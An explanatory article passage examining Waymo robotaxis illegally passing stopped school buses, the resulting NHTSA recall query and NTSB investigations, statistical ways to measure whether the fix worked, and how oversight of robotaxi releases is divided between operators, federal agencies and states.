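Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows the industry's best practices. But even a low error rate matters in a large fleet. If assistants answered 1,000 such questions a week and got one in 200 wrong, five cars a week would pass a bus illegally. A second assistant could catch many of these errors, but if both received the same unclear image, they would be more likely to make the same mistake. Alternatively, the car could stay stopped while its software detected flashing lights, whatever the assistant answered.

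Five vehicles besides the Waymo passed the bus that morning. This gives some support to Peña's point that human drivers do this too, but one stop is far too little data to compare their rate with Waymo's.

The NTSB also mentions an incident on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

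### What the recall query can settle

NHTSA closed its first investigation in November 2026 and opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* lists it as RQ26006, opened on 6 November. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, 17 November 2025.

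That shows that the problem continued after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the remedy date, and almost a year passed between that date and the query. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 40 in the second, two-thirds would have happened after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to about three. Growth in the fleet and the school holidays would also affect the totals.

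Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened on 22 September 2025.

A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo passed illegally. If 1,000 cars each met one such bus every school day, they would meet 30,000 in six weeks. If none passed illegally, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 10,000. An operator can therefore check this fix on the road within weeks, but would need years to check a claim about collisions with children. Waymo does not appear to have published the number of encounters.

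### Who checks the decision to release?

In the United States, operators largely decide this themselves. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new vehicle technology in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards. A vehicle that does not meet the standards needs an exemption, such as the one NHTSA granted Zoox for its purpose-built robotaxi. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla properly certified its new Cybercab, according to the Los Angeles Times.

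Waymo applies its own approval guidelines to decide whether each new version is ready, and uses a safety case to check that this process is sound. Its internal committees also decided on the school bus correction and the recall.

States can add their own checks. California's Public Utilities Commission controls the expansion of robotaxi services into new cities, and the state's DMV can restrict or suspend driverless operation, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. Cities have less power, and San Diego's council has asked the state for authority over when and how robotaxis operate there.

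Recalls were designed for vehicles that owners take to a garage, so they are less suited to a company that can update its whole fleet's software in days. Waymo supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to such software, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. Investigations also take much longer than updates. Koopman expected the NTSB to need 12 to 24 months for its final report on the school buses, and Waymo will probably have replaced the software several times by then.
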